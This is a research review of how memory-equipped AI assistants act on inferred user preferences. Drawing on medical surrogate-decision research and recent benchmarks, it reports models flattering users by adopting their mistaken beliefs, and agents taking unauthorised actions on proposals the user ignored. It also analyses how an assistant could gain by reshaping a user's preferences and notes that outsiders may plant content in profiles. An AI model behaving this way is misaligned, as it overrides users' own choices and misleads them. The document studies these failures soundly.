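Rather than ask first, an assistant can often act on an assumption and tell the user what it assumed. For example, it can book a table and say, "I chose somewhere quiet because you usually prefer it. I can change it if you like." In the rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI similarly warns that trivial questions may waste the user's time and "may be better if stated as an assumption that the user can correct". It makes an exception when a wrong assumption would do too much harm, such as sending an ex a text meant for the user's spouse.

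The earlier rule extends easily to this case. Let $s$ be the cost of reading the statement, $d$ the chance that the user notices a mistake in time and $r$ the cost of correcting it. The average cost is

$$s + (1-p)\left[d\,r + (1-d)\,L\right].$$

Suppose an assistant is 80% sure of a booking detail, and that the inconvenience to the user is 20 for an uncorrected mistake, 2 for changing the booking, 1 for answering a question and 0.1 for reading a stated assumption. If the user would notice 90% of mistakes, the average inconvenience is 0.86 when the assistant states its assumption, 1 when it asks and 4 when it acts silently. If the user would notice only half, stating the assumption averages 2.3, so asking is better. When nobody can undo the action, as with a sent email, the statement comes too late to help.

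An assistant can also reduce the harm from a mistake by doing less. When LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user finish. A dinner assistant could suggest three restaurants, or hold a table without paying a deposit.

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that the right response also depends on why the assistant is unsure. If it has little information about this user, a question could help. If the user likes variety, more questions won't produce a fixed preference, and the assistant might do better to rotate between options or choose one that is easy to reverse. They suggest that assistants name their evidence, such as "you accepted it on the last three workdays", instead of reporting a figure such as 72% confidence. The paper reports no experiment, but a user can check a claim about three workdays much more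 easily than a percentage.

Assistants often leave such assumptions unstated. In *Remembered as Brief*, model judges found an unstated assumption about the user in at most 3% of answers when the memory was neutral. With several other kinds of memory, the rate was 34% to 58% for DeepSeek and 14% to 33% for Gemini. The measure is noisy, because three irrelevant lines of memory raised DeepSeek's rate as much as notes about an anxious user did.

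If an assistant states an assumption and the user doesn't reply, the user may agree or may not have read it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. An assistant offers to decline future sales pitches on its own, and the user either accepts or moves on without responding. When another pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user accepted the offer and ask if they didn't respond. Across four memory systems and four models, mostly small, agents handled both versions correctly in at most 23% of pairs.

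The stored notes help explain the failures. In two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, 86% to 100% of the ignored proposals that remained in memory were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user. Turning memory on made the agents 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to carry out an ignored proposal.

Chen and colleagues reduced these errors with a ledger that recorded who had proposed each arrangement, whether the user had accepted it and where it applied. Software checked the ledger before any consequential action. With one memory system, unauthorised actions fell from 44% to 8% for a Qwen model and from 30% to 9% for a DeepSeek model. But the Qwen model handled both versions of the conversation correctly only 51% of the time, up from 21%.

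## Whether a prediction of the user's wishes is the user's word

When a user accepts an assistant's offer to decline future sales pitches, the assistant has their agreement. For most details that a short request leaves out, it has only notes about the user and a prediction of what they would want. People disagree about whether acting on that prediction follows the user's word or replaces it.

### The case for carrying words forward

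People generally expect an assistant to keep applying what they have told it. For example, a user who says in March that they are vegetarian would expect dinner suggestions in October to be vegetarian. Without memory, the assistant can't take the earlier statement into account unless the user repeats it.

Repetition is most tiresome for people with a lot to explain. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) quotes a newsletter that suggests telling ChatGPT, "Remember that I'm a working mom juggling two kids and a creative business". Gaertner criticises the way companies market memory, but grants that not having to explain this every time would be a real relief for such a user. Memory also helps people who find it hard to specify what they want. A user who couldn't describe their taste in restaurants can still turn down three loud ones, and an assistant that remembers this can suggest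 quieter places.

People who know each other well leave much unsaid. Between old friends, "the usual place on Friday" is a complete instruction, and the friend who books it is doing what the speaker asked. The speaker chose those words because they knew how the friend would understand them. If users start speaking to assistants this way, an assistant that ignored its memory would misread them.

### The case that a prediction replaces them

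This kind of shorthand works only if both sides know what they share. Most users have little idea what their profile contains. The participants in Dash and colleagues' study had requested only about 4% of their saved memories, so they can't have chosen their words with the rest in mind.

Gaertner similarly contrasts a log with friends, who forget, misremember and check in. This is a little unfair to assistants, which can check in and do make mistakes. But a stored note doesn't fade as a friend's impression does, and the user isn't there when the system writes it. The system selects, generalises and rewords. Each step may be reasonable, but a note such as "prefers quiet restaurants" is still a sentence the user never said, applied to an evening they weren't talking about.

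The objection would stand even if the notes were perfect, because predicting that someone would agree is different from their agreeing. A neighbour may be certain, and right, that you would lend them your car, but they still shouldn't take it while you are out. A person who agrees gives permission and accepts some responsibility for what follows, and they have done neither if their agreement was only predicted, even correctly.

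### Accuracy, endorsement and authorisation

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A prediction is accurate if it matches what the user would have chosen. The user endorses it if they approve on seeing it. They authorise an action if they have given the assistant permission to take it. These often go together, but they don't have to:

| What happens | Accurate? | Endorsed? | Authorised? |
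|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for suggestions, and the assistant books the place they would have picked | Yes | Probably | No |
| The user says "book anywhere you like", and the assistant picks somewhere they find too loud | No | No | Yes |
| The user says "surprise me", and is delighted by a place they would never have picked | No | Yes | Yes |
| The user says "order my usual", and regrets the late-night burger they would have ordered anyway | Yes | No | Yes |

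Most tests of memory measure accuracy. Users' endorsement of a description is harder to interpret, since they may approve it simply because it sounds right. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (2026), Grant Blashki, a doctor at the University of Melbourne, describes a summary of his year that ChatGPT gave him. It covered 909 conversations and three recurring themes, and came with a pixel-art still life that included a stethoscope and a hang drum. He found the portrait uncomfortably accurate and was bothered that he had "accepted it without question". His experience suggests that people may check very little when they approve a portrait on sight, though it doesn't show that they accept false ones.

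Authorisation has to come before the action, and it has limits. A user who switches memory on has allowed the assistant to remember things and use them in its answers. That is hard to interpret as permission to spend money based on an inferred preference.

### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors have long acted on predictions of what patients would want. When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors in many countries turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who tries to decide as the patient would have. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have chosen and a normative claim that others ought to act on the answer. Evidence about how accurate predictions are can help answer the counterfactual question, but it cannot establish that others ought to act on them.

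Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report their 2006 systematic review of 16 studies. In these studies, patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law.

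Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either, according to the review, but the evidence is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, but *I Wish I Knew* cites research on a diverse group of couples in which planning for future care did not predict how well people knew their partners' preferences.

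Shalowitz and colleagues then compared the surrogates, who had often known the patient for years, with a crude rule drawn from opinion surveys. The rule used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where a comparison was possible, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

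High accuracy can also come from easy questions. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for a stroke, and the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time. The study also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if the surrogates' answers were unrelated to their patients' answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, 97.5% of patients wanted the drug and 97.5% of surrogates predicted that they would. They agreed in 96% of cases, but chance alone would have produced about 95.1%, so kappa was only 0.18. Somebody who had never met the patients and always guessed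 "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time, more often than the surrogates were.

The same caution applies to assistants. An assistant that assumes dinner is at about seven will usually be right, even if it has no information about the person who asked.

### The personalised predictor and its critics

Some ethicists objected that a population rule, however accurate, fails to respect patients because it ignores their own values and reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed further training a language model on a person's own emails, posts, medical records and questionnaire answers, then asking it what that person would choose.

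Earp and colleagues give the example of a 26-year-old woman who is in a persistent vegetative state and has left no instructions. Her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Population data might show that most women like her would refuse further tube feeding, while a model trained on her own writing might indicate that she would want it. Earp and colleagues say that use of the tool should be voluntary whenever possible, and that people should be able to exclude sources such as old social media posts. They accept that people can have preferences about how others predict their wishes, as well as about the treatment.

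In one of the critical replies, *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) argued that such digital twins do not respect patient autonomy. They later helped build an early version of a similar tool, using different machine-learning methods. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that the tool's accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as relatives usually achieve.

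Annoni's objection in *It is not about autonomy* (2025) would apply even to a perfect predictor. According to Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), Annoni holds that respecting autonomy requires a preference that the patient expressed through a specific act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive. Inclinations that someone else infers from old messages don't qualify. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, helps explain the disagreement by distinguishing two meanings of autonomy. An accurate prediction helps if autonomy means that decisions fit the person's own preferences, but neither a prediction nor a relative's guess helps if it means making the decision oneself.

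Marchegiani argues that if a patient's messages state a relevant preference, doctors and family would do better to read the messages, with their dates and context, than a model's version of them. If the messages contain nothing relevant, the model will fall back on patterns from its general training, and its answer may sound like the patient without reflecting what they wanted. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool that would show the patient's actual words for and against a treatment, with the date and source of each.

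An assistant could do something similar by showing the user "In March you wrote that Saturday's place was too loud for your mother" instead of "You prefer quiet restaurants". The quotation makes it easier to see that the remark may not apply to Friday. The system still has influence, because software chooses which quotations to show. Marchegiani also acknowledges that quoting messages exposes more private information, including other people's.

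All these proposals assume that nobody can ask the patient. Earp and colleagues defend their predictor by arguing that critics should compare it with the real alternative, which is often a distressed relative's guess. That is a good defence in a hospital, but an assistant can usually ask its user, and being right about as often as a relative is a poor reason not to. The comparison with medicine works better when an assistant is carrying out a long task overnight and would otherwise have to stop until the user woke up.

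Earp and colleagues credit two of their critics, Ballantyne and Style, with suggesting that the predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to approve or edit while still able to. An assistant could likewise turn its profile into draft custom instructions. Once the user had read and corrected them, they would be closer to the user's own word than an inferred preference is. Blashki's experience, however, is a reason to require more than one quick tap for approval.

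### Simulating real people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised with newer models) tested how well language models can stand in for particular individuals. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults. Each spent about two hours telling an AI voice interviewer about their life and opinions, then completed surveys, economic games and experiments. They answered the same questions again two weeks later. In the revised version, Claude Opus 5.5 received different kinds of information about each person and predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the information the model had.

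| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| A short description they wrote of themselves | 59.7% |
| Their interview | 69.4% |
| Their other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Their interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Their own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Because people don't answer consistently themselves, researchers sometimes divide a simulation's accuracy by the accuracy of the retest. The best simulation here scores 92% by this calculation, but giving the most common answer, which ignores the person completely, would score 75%. A fairer summary is that the interview and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency.

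Park and colleagues' results also weaken Marchegiani's dilemma, in which nearly all data is either a stated preference or irrelevant. Participants stated the answer to about one question in ten in their interviews, but gave some basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Wishes are often harder to infer than facts like that, but inconclusive evidence about them can still be relevant.

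Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less benefit from personal information. They built simulations, or digital twins, of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and choices. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people, measuring 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share news articles. On questions with a numerical scale, they defined accuracy as

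$$1 - \frac{\text{average distance between the twin's answer and the person's}}{\text{range of the scale}}.$$

Random answers scored 0.629 on this measure, and a model with no personal information scored 0.734. Demographic details raised the score to 0.746, and the full set of answers raised it to 0.748, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The full information was more useful for telling people apart. The average correlation between the twins' answers and people's own was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might predict 3 for both, while the full twins might predict 3 and 5. Both are off by one point on average, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. An assistant choosing a restaurant for one person benefits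 little from knowing that they like noise slightly more than someone else does.

The two studies used different measures, so their headline figures aren't directly comparable. The tasks probably explain part of the difference in results. Park and colleagues mostly predicted attitudes from other attitudes and life history, whereas many of Peng and colleagues' studies put people in unfamiliar situations. The models also differed, although Peng and colleagues tried several alternatives to GPT-4.1, including Gemini 3 Pro, and got modest results at best. They also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to each question. Its correlation stayed below 0.29, so a large part of the problem seems to be that the questionnaires lack the information needed to predict the answers.

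### New choices, unusual tastes and changed minds

Many of an assistant's decisions commit the user to something, which survey answers usually don't. The nearest equivalent in Park and colleagues' study was a set of five economic games, in which participants could win real money by sharing, trusting or cooperating. Detailed interviews and surveys didn't help predict what participants would do in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with all the data, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulations tended to act more like textbook self-interested players than the participants did.

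Predictions also tend to fail people with unusual tastes. Suppose a system predicts a user's preference by mixing evidence about them, $x_u$, with what is typical, $\bar{x}$:

$$\hat{x}_u = w\,x_u + (1-w)\,\bar{x}.$$

If the evidence is correct, the error is $(1-w)\,|x_u - \bar{x}|$, which grows with the user's distance from the average. Suppose people rate how lively they like restaurants to be on a scale from 1 to 7, the average is 3, and $w$ is one half. The system will predict 3.5 for someone who wants a 4, but only 5 for someone who wants a 7. It will serve most users well but will be consistently wrong about those far from the average, who most need accurate predictions.

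The digital twins showed this pattern. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of 164 outcomes, and were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. Relatives distort predictions in a different way. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, they cannot entirely put their own wishes aside.

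Average accuracy hides these failures. In one survey cited by Shalowitz and colleagues, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that always predicted refusal would be right about that 75% and wrong about the other 25%. Peng and colleagues found that the twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Better information can reduce such gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, the difference in accuracy between education groups fell from 6.9 points with demographics alone to 2.7 with interviews and surveys, and the difference between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6.

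A change of mind is harder still, because the old evidence was accurate when the user supplied it. Marchegiani imagines Alice, who has belonged for most of her life to a church that forbids withdrawing life support. She has recently told a friend about her doubts, but still repeats the church's view to her family because she fears their judgement. The older view appears far more often in her messages, so a model trained on them would probably reproduce it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life care preferences unpredictably.

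Even a perfect record of a user's answers can be out of date. Park and colleagues' participants gave a different answer to about one question in five after only two weeks. Some of those differences were surely slips or indecision, and not every survey question matters much to the person answering it. But an assistant that had stored their first answers word for word, without inferring anything, would still have gotten about a fifth of the second answers wrong.

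### Preferences that people form when asked

This instability supports an objection to the idea of a user's own word. People often form a preference only when asked, and the wording of the question and the options on offer affect the result. In the attraction effect, adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the others makes that other option more popular. In the compromise effect, people favour whichever option falls in the middle. On this view, an explicit instruction is also constructed, so an assistant that predicts one isn't replacing anything more authentic.

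The objection is partly right, and it is also a problem for predictions. If a user has no view on noise until they see a list of restaurants, the assistant has no existing preference to predict. It can only predict the view they would form from a particular list, and a different list might lead to a different view. The digital twins weren't good at this either, since they showed neither the attraction effect nor the compromise effect.

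But the objection doesn't apply equally to all preferences. A user who has been vegetarian for ten years, or who can't eat gluten, had that preference before the assistant asked. An instruction also doesn't need to report an existing preference to have authority. Someone who picks the Thai restaurant on a whim has still picked it, and an assistant that books the Italian one based on their history has overruled them.

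If people form preferences by choosing, the difference between asking and predicting matters more. Suppose the assistant asks, "Quiet or lively on Friday?" and the user, who hadn't thought about it, says "Lively, I suppose." The question may have influenced the answer, but the user has now considered Friday and made a choice. If the assistant assumes "quiet" from past dinners, the user does neither. The user may be happy to leave such decisions to the assistant, as plenty of people would be, but they can choose to do that only if someone offers them the choice.

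## How acting on a profile changes the user's views and choices

When an assistant acts on a guess about a user, it also shapes the evidence it will later use to check that guess. Suppose it guesses that the user likes quiet restaurants and books them. The user accepts most of the bookings, and the assistant logs each acceptance as further evidence that they like quiet, even though they may never have had a preference about noise.

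### How a profile confirms itself

Let $q$ be the share of dinners for which the user would pick a quiet place if they chose freely. A system with no evidence might start from a distribution called Beta(1,1), which treats every value of $q$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If it counts each accepted booking as a choice of quiet and each rejected one as a choice against it, then after $a$ acceptances and $r$ rejections its estimate of $q$ is

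$$\frac{1 + a}{2 + a + r}.$$

Suppose a user doesn't care about noise and accepts 90% of bookings because accepting is easy. After ten quiet bookings and nine acceptances, the estimate rises from 50% to 10/12, or 83%. After 100 bookings and 90 acceptances, it is 89%. More data only brings the estimate closer to 90%, the rate at which the user accepts defaults. If the assistant had started with lively restaurants, the profile would have listed the same user as liking noise, with equal confidence.

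The system could avoid this error by recording which choices were its own defaults. It could then compare how often different kinds of user would accept them. Suppose that people who prefer quiet accept 95% of quiet bookings and people with no preference accept 90%. Starting from even odds between the two, nine acceptances and one rejection change the odds to

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{9} \times \frac{0.05}{0.10} \approx 0.81,$$

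which is a 45% probability that the user prefers quiet. The ten dinners are therefore slight evidence against the preference. With these numbers, it takes about 13 acceptances to outweigh one rejection.

The assistant could also vary the default, booking five quiet places and five lively ones. If a rejected booking leads to a restaurant of the other kind, the user with no preference ends up somewhere quiet about five times in ten, and the estimate stays near 50%. Someone who prefers quiet and turns down 60% of the lively bookings ends up somewhere quiet about eight times, which gives an estimate of 73%. But this person also sits through about two lively dinners. Asking "quiet or lively?" without preselecting either would usually be an easier way to find out.

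### When memory agrees with the user

Beliefs can go through a similar loop. In one form of memory-induced sycophancy, a user makes a claim, the assistant stores it, and a later answer relies on it. The user may then take that answer as independent confirmation of the claim.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, tested 18 models on 500 samples, each of which paired a question with a set of stored memories. In 200 samples, the model should have left out memories from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, the memories included a belief or trait that invited agreement, although the question called for an objective answer. The last 100 tested whether models used memories that they needed. The table gives failure rates for some of the models:

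| Model | Irrelevant memories, one answer | Irrelevant memories, any of three | Sycophancy, one answer | Sycophancy, any of three | Useful memories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4% | 36% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 18% | 76% | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 13% | 69.5% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% | 59.5% | 95.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% | 86% | 99% | 100% | 5% |
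| Median of all 18 | 28% | 53% | 87% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

The paper's main results are median failure rates of 53% and 97%, where a sample counts as failed if any one of three answers failed. The rates for single answers are lower, especially for irrelevant memories, but most models still failed most of the sycophancy samples.

The researchers searched for samples that would make models fail, so these rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote candidate memories and questions, three other models answered, and a judge model scored how badly they had failed. The search then produced variations on the candidates that caused the worst failures. The researchers tested the best of these on three more models, removed near-duplicates and had people discard unnatural ones. For irrelevant memories, 251 of 875 candidates reached the human check. Pulipaka and colleagues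 suggest that the sycophancy samples nevertheless "approximate deployment risk", which is hard to accept because the questions were selected for making models fail.

Their control experiments are more informative. When five models answered the sycophancy questions without any memories, they failed about 30% of the time on average. That rate may be too high, because the judge could still see the memories and might have read agreement into answers that had nothing to do with them. When the researchers gave models the memories of a different, randomly chosen user, sycophancy failures fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%. So the content of the memories accounts for most of the failures, even if the samples are unusually difficult.

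Filtering memories by relevance does little to reduce sycophancy. When a separate model chose which memories to pass on, failures with irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 31%, but sycophancy hardly changed. That makes sense, since a user's belief about investing is relevant to a question about investing. The assistant needs to treat that belief as the user's opinion, not as evidence about investments. A strict similarity threshold cut sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but only by removing so many memories that models missed useful ones 97% of the time.

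### What a stored note leaves out

The way a memory system writes its notes can make sycophancy worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user held a mistaken belief, such as that a knee normally bends to no more than 115 degrees. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or only a memory system's notes on it. They measured the share of questions that the model answered correctly without any context but answered with the user's mistake once it had the conversation or notes.

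Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's view on 1.6% of moral questions when given the full conversation, and on 40.2% when given notes from the memory system Mem0. The increase on science and medical questions was much smaller, from 6.1% to 10.2%. All five models tested became more sycophantic with Mem0 on both kinds of question.

Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to notes that keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. On moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate with Mem0 was 43.7% when the assistant in the original conversation had supported the user and barely lower, at 42.1%, when it had objected. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the objection and said so. But people often change their minds later or don't say so, and then the old belief stays in memory.

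Because memory makes the assistant follow the user, it can also improve accuracy when the user is right. When the simulated user had been right and the model initially wrong, the stored information corrected between 38% and 87% of the model's errors, depending on the subject and memory system.

An assistant can record a claim as more certain than the user made it sound. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two personal agents that decide what to save. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had. Follow-up answers in a new session relied on the claim 68.1% of the time when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't. Agents may be more likely to save claims they would have accepted anyway, which would explain part of the gap. But a strong instruction against saving reduced reliance on the claim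 to the level of runs with no note, so the note itself seems to have an effect.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of factual questions correctly without memory and 56% to 63% with seven memory systems. Instructing the model to use memory only when appropriate helped considerably when it had the full conversation and a memory conflicted with the evidence. But the same instruction lowered performance by 13% to 21% on tasks where the model should have personalised its answer. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made the results worse.

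### Real histories and newer models

Those studies used simulated users, but Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who sent GPT 4.1 Mini an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

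| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with past conversations (points) | Change with a memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from, which fits Bensal and colleagues' results. But the profile came with a prompt to personalise the answer, which may account for some of the increase. The user's own details may not be the main cause either, because unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, which contained nothing about the user, raised the rate by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

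In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw agreement from a model and labelled whether each claim deserved agreement. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different simulated user also raised it, while long analytical text slightly lowered it.

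The seven-point increase is far smaller than the largest increases in Jain and colleagues' study, but the two tests differ too much to show that models have improved. Mao and colleagues offer better evidence of progress, because they ran the same tasks on several generations of models and found that later ones failed less often. A saved note still more than doubled the later models' failure rate.

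### Whether views and tastes narrow in practice

If an assistant keeps repeating a user's opinions and recommending their favourite restaurants, the user's views and tastes might narrow. This would happen only if the answers became narrower and then influenced the user.

There is reasonable evidence that memory makes a model's answers less varied. Hu and colleagues asked models 882 open-ended questions on different aspects of users' interests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured variety as 1 minus the average similarity between answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o-mini scored 72 without memory and between 54 and 63 with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 63 to between 40 and 53. Some of this drop is intended, since dinner suggestions for a vegetarian should have something in common.

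Political answers can also shift towards the user. In a study by Jain and colleagues, participants read policy explanations that models wrote with and without the participants' conversation history. The explanations covered ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, and participants rated on a four-point scale how closely each one reflected their own politics. Conversation history made no significant difference to the ratings on average. But when a model inferred a participant's politics very accurately, using the history raised the ratings by a quarter to half a point. Participants rated the two versions differently about half the time, so the differences were often noticeable.

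There is much less evidence that users themselves change. Jain and colleagues did not track their participants' beliefs over time. They cite an earlier study in which people searched more selectively when they used language models to learn about political topics, but that study was about search behavior, not memory. They also mention a man who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation with ChatGPT, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. Such cases show that a long conversation can end with a badly mistaken belief, but not how common this is or whether stored memories contribute.

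Narrower suggestions can matter even if the user's tastes don't change. In the earlier example, the profile favours eight restaurants out of 64. A user who accepts nine in ten bookings will seldom try the other 56, so they have little chance of discovering one they would have liked. The profile will look accurate, and the user may be satisfied.

### Which self to serve

Acting on a profile may also change the user's actual tastes. Someone who never cared about noise may come to dislike it after a year of dinners at quiet restaurants the assistant chose. The profile would then be correct, partly because the assistant acted on it. Whether the assistant has served this user well depends on whether we judge by the user's earlier tastes or the later ones.

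Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem mathematically. Write $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ for the assistant's action and $\theta_t$ for the user's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The assistant's action can change both the situation and the state of mind. $R_\theta$ is how highly a user in state $\theta$ rates what happens. An assistant that tries to please the user at every moment over $H$ steps maximises

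$$U = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

Scoring each action by the user's preferences at the time can reward the assistant for changing those preferences. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and rates the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Showing him one at every step for ten steps therefore scores 800. With three or more steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

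Using $\theta_0$ in every term makes the original Bob the judge throughout. That protects him from conversion, but if he had started as a believer, the assistant would try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a weakness in each:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The assistant gains by making the user easier to please |
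| The user at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| The user at the start | The assistant holds the user to old preferences, or makes their later self miserable |
| The user as they would have become without the assistant | The assistant cannot help them develop further, and may still influence them badly |
| The user at each moment, with no influence on their preferences allowed | Almost every useful action may be off limits |
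| The user now, ignoring all later steps | Clickbait still pays, and the assistant cannot plan ahead |
| One version of the user, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
| Every version the user could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the assistant | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Judging an assistant's actions by the user's original preferences can fail even when those preferences are sincere. For example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he knows it may not make him happy. If the assistant encourages him and he succeeds, he will hate the life, but an assistant that considers only his original preferences will keep encouraging him.

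Carroll and colleagues suggest that training assistants on human ratings often resembles the second standard, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. This could help explain flattery. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and often in cases where agreement was appropriate.

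The deliberately simple examples show that each standard can fail, but not how often. The incentive to change users also comes from training a system to maximise a score that it can raise by influencing them. An assistant that only reads a profile and books a table has no such incentive, though it can still influence a user by accident, as with the quiet dinners. The theory remains useful for these assistants because it assumes that the system always knows the user's preferences perfectly. Better inference would fix the mistaken estimate of 83% but would not settle which of the user's preferences should count.

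Carroll and colleagues' first example is close to what a personal assistant might face. Alice, who has health problems, asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Both instructions are explicit, and she gave the first in anticipation of the second, so it deserves more weight than an inferred preference for salads. But refusing outright would let her earlier request override her present one, and she may have good reasons for changing her mind. A sensible assistant could remind her once of her earlier request, then place the order if she still wants it. It should not record the order as evidence that she has given up on her diet.

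## Who can steer a user through the profile

An assistant can influence its user by accident, for example by booking quiet restaurants until the user comes to dislike noise. The profile behind those bookings could also help someone influence the user on purpose. The company that runs the assistant could use the profile to persuade the user or sell them something. An outsider could try to add content to the profile through a web page, document or message that the assistant reads.

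### What a profile adds to a sales pitch

Suppose a restaurant chain pays an assistant's developer for bookings. A profile lets the assistant tailor its recommendation to each user instead of recommending the chain to everyone in much the same way, and it could do this without saying anything false. It can choose the argument, mentioning the quiet back room to one user and the gluten-free menu to another. It can choose the moment, perhaps late on a Friday when the user is too tired to compare places. It can also choose the framing, presenting the same meal as a treat to someone who feels overworked and as a bargain to someone worried about money.

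*MERIT* (2026) describes a research system for selling insurance. Its memory holds information a seller might want to keep: a summary of each conversation, an estimate of how persuadable the customer is, and a record of the bargaining, including the discounts the customer asked for and the agent's offers. A language model adds a description of which concessions worked. An assistant working for the user would have little need to estimate how persuadable the user is.

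To find out what a profile contributes, researchers have to compare the same persuader with and without it. If $Y$ is people's average agreement with the persuader's side afterwards, then

$$Y_{\text{AI with profile}} - Y_{\text{no persuasion}} = \underbrace{(Y_{\text{AI}} - Y_{\text{no persuasion}})}_{\text{general persuasiveness}} + \underbrace{(Y_{\text{AI with profile}} - Y_{\text{AI}})}_{\text{personalisation}}.$$

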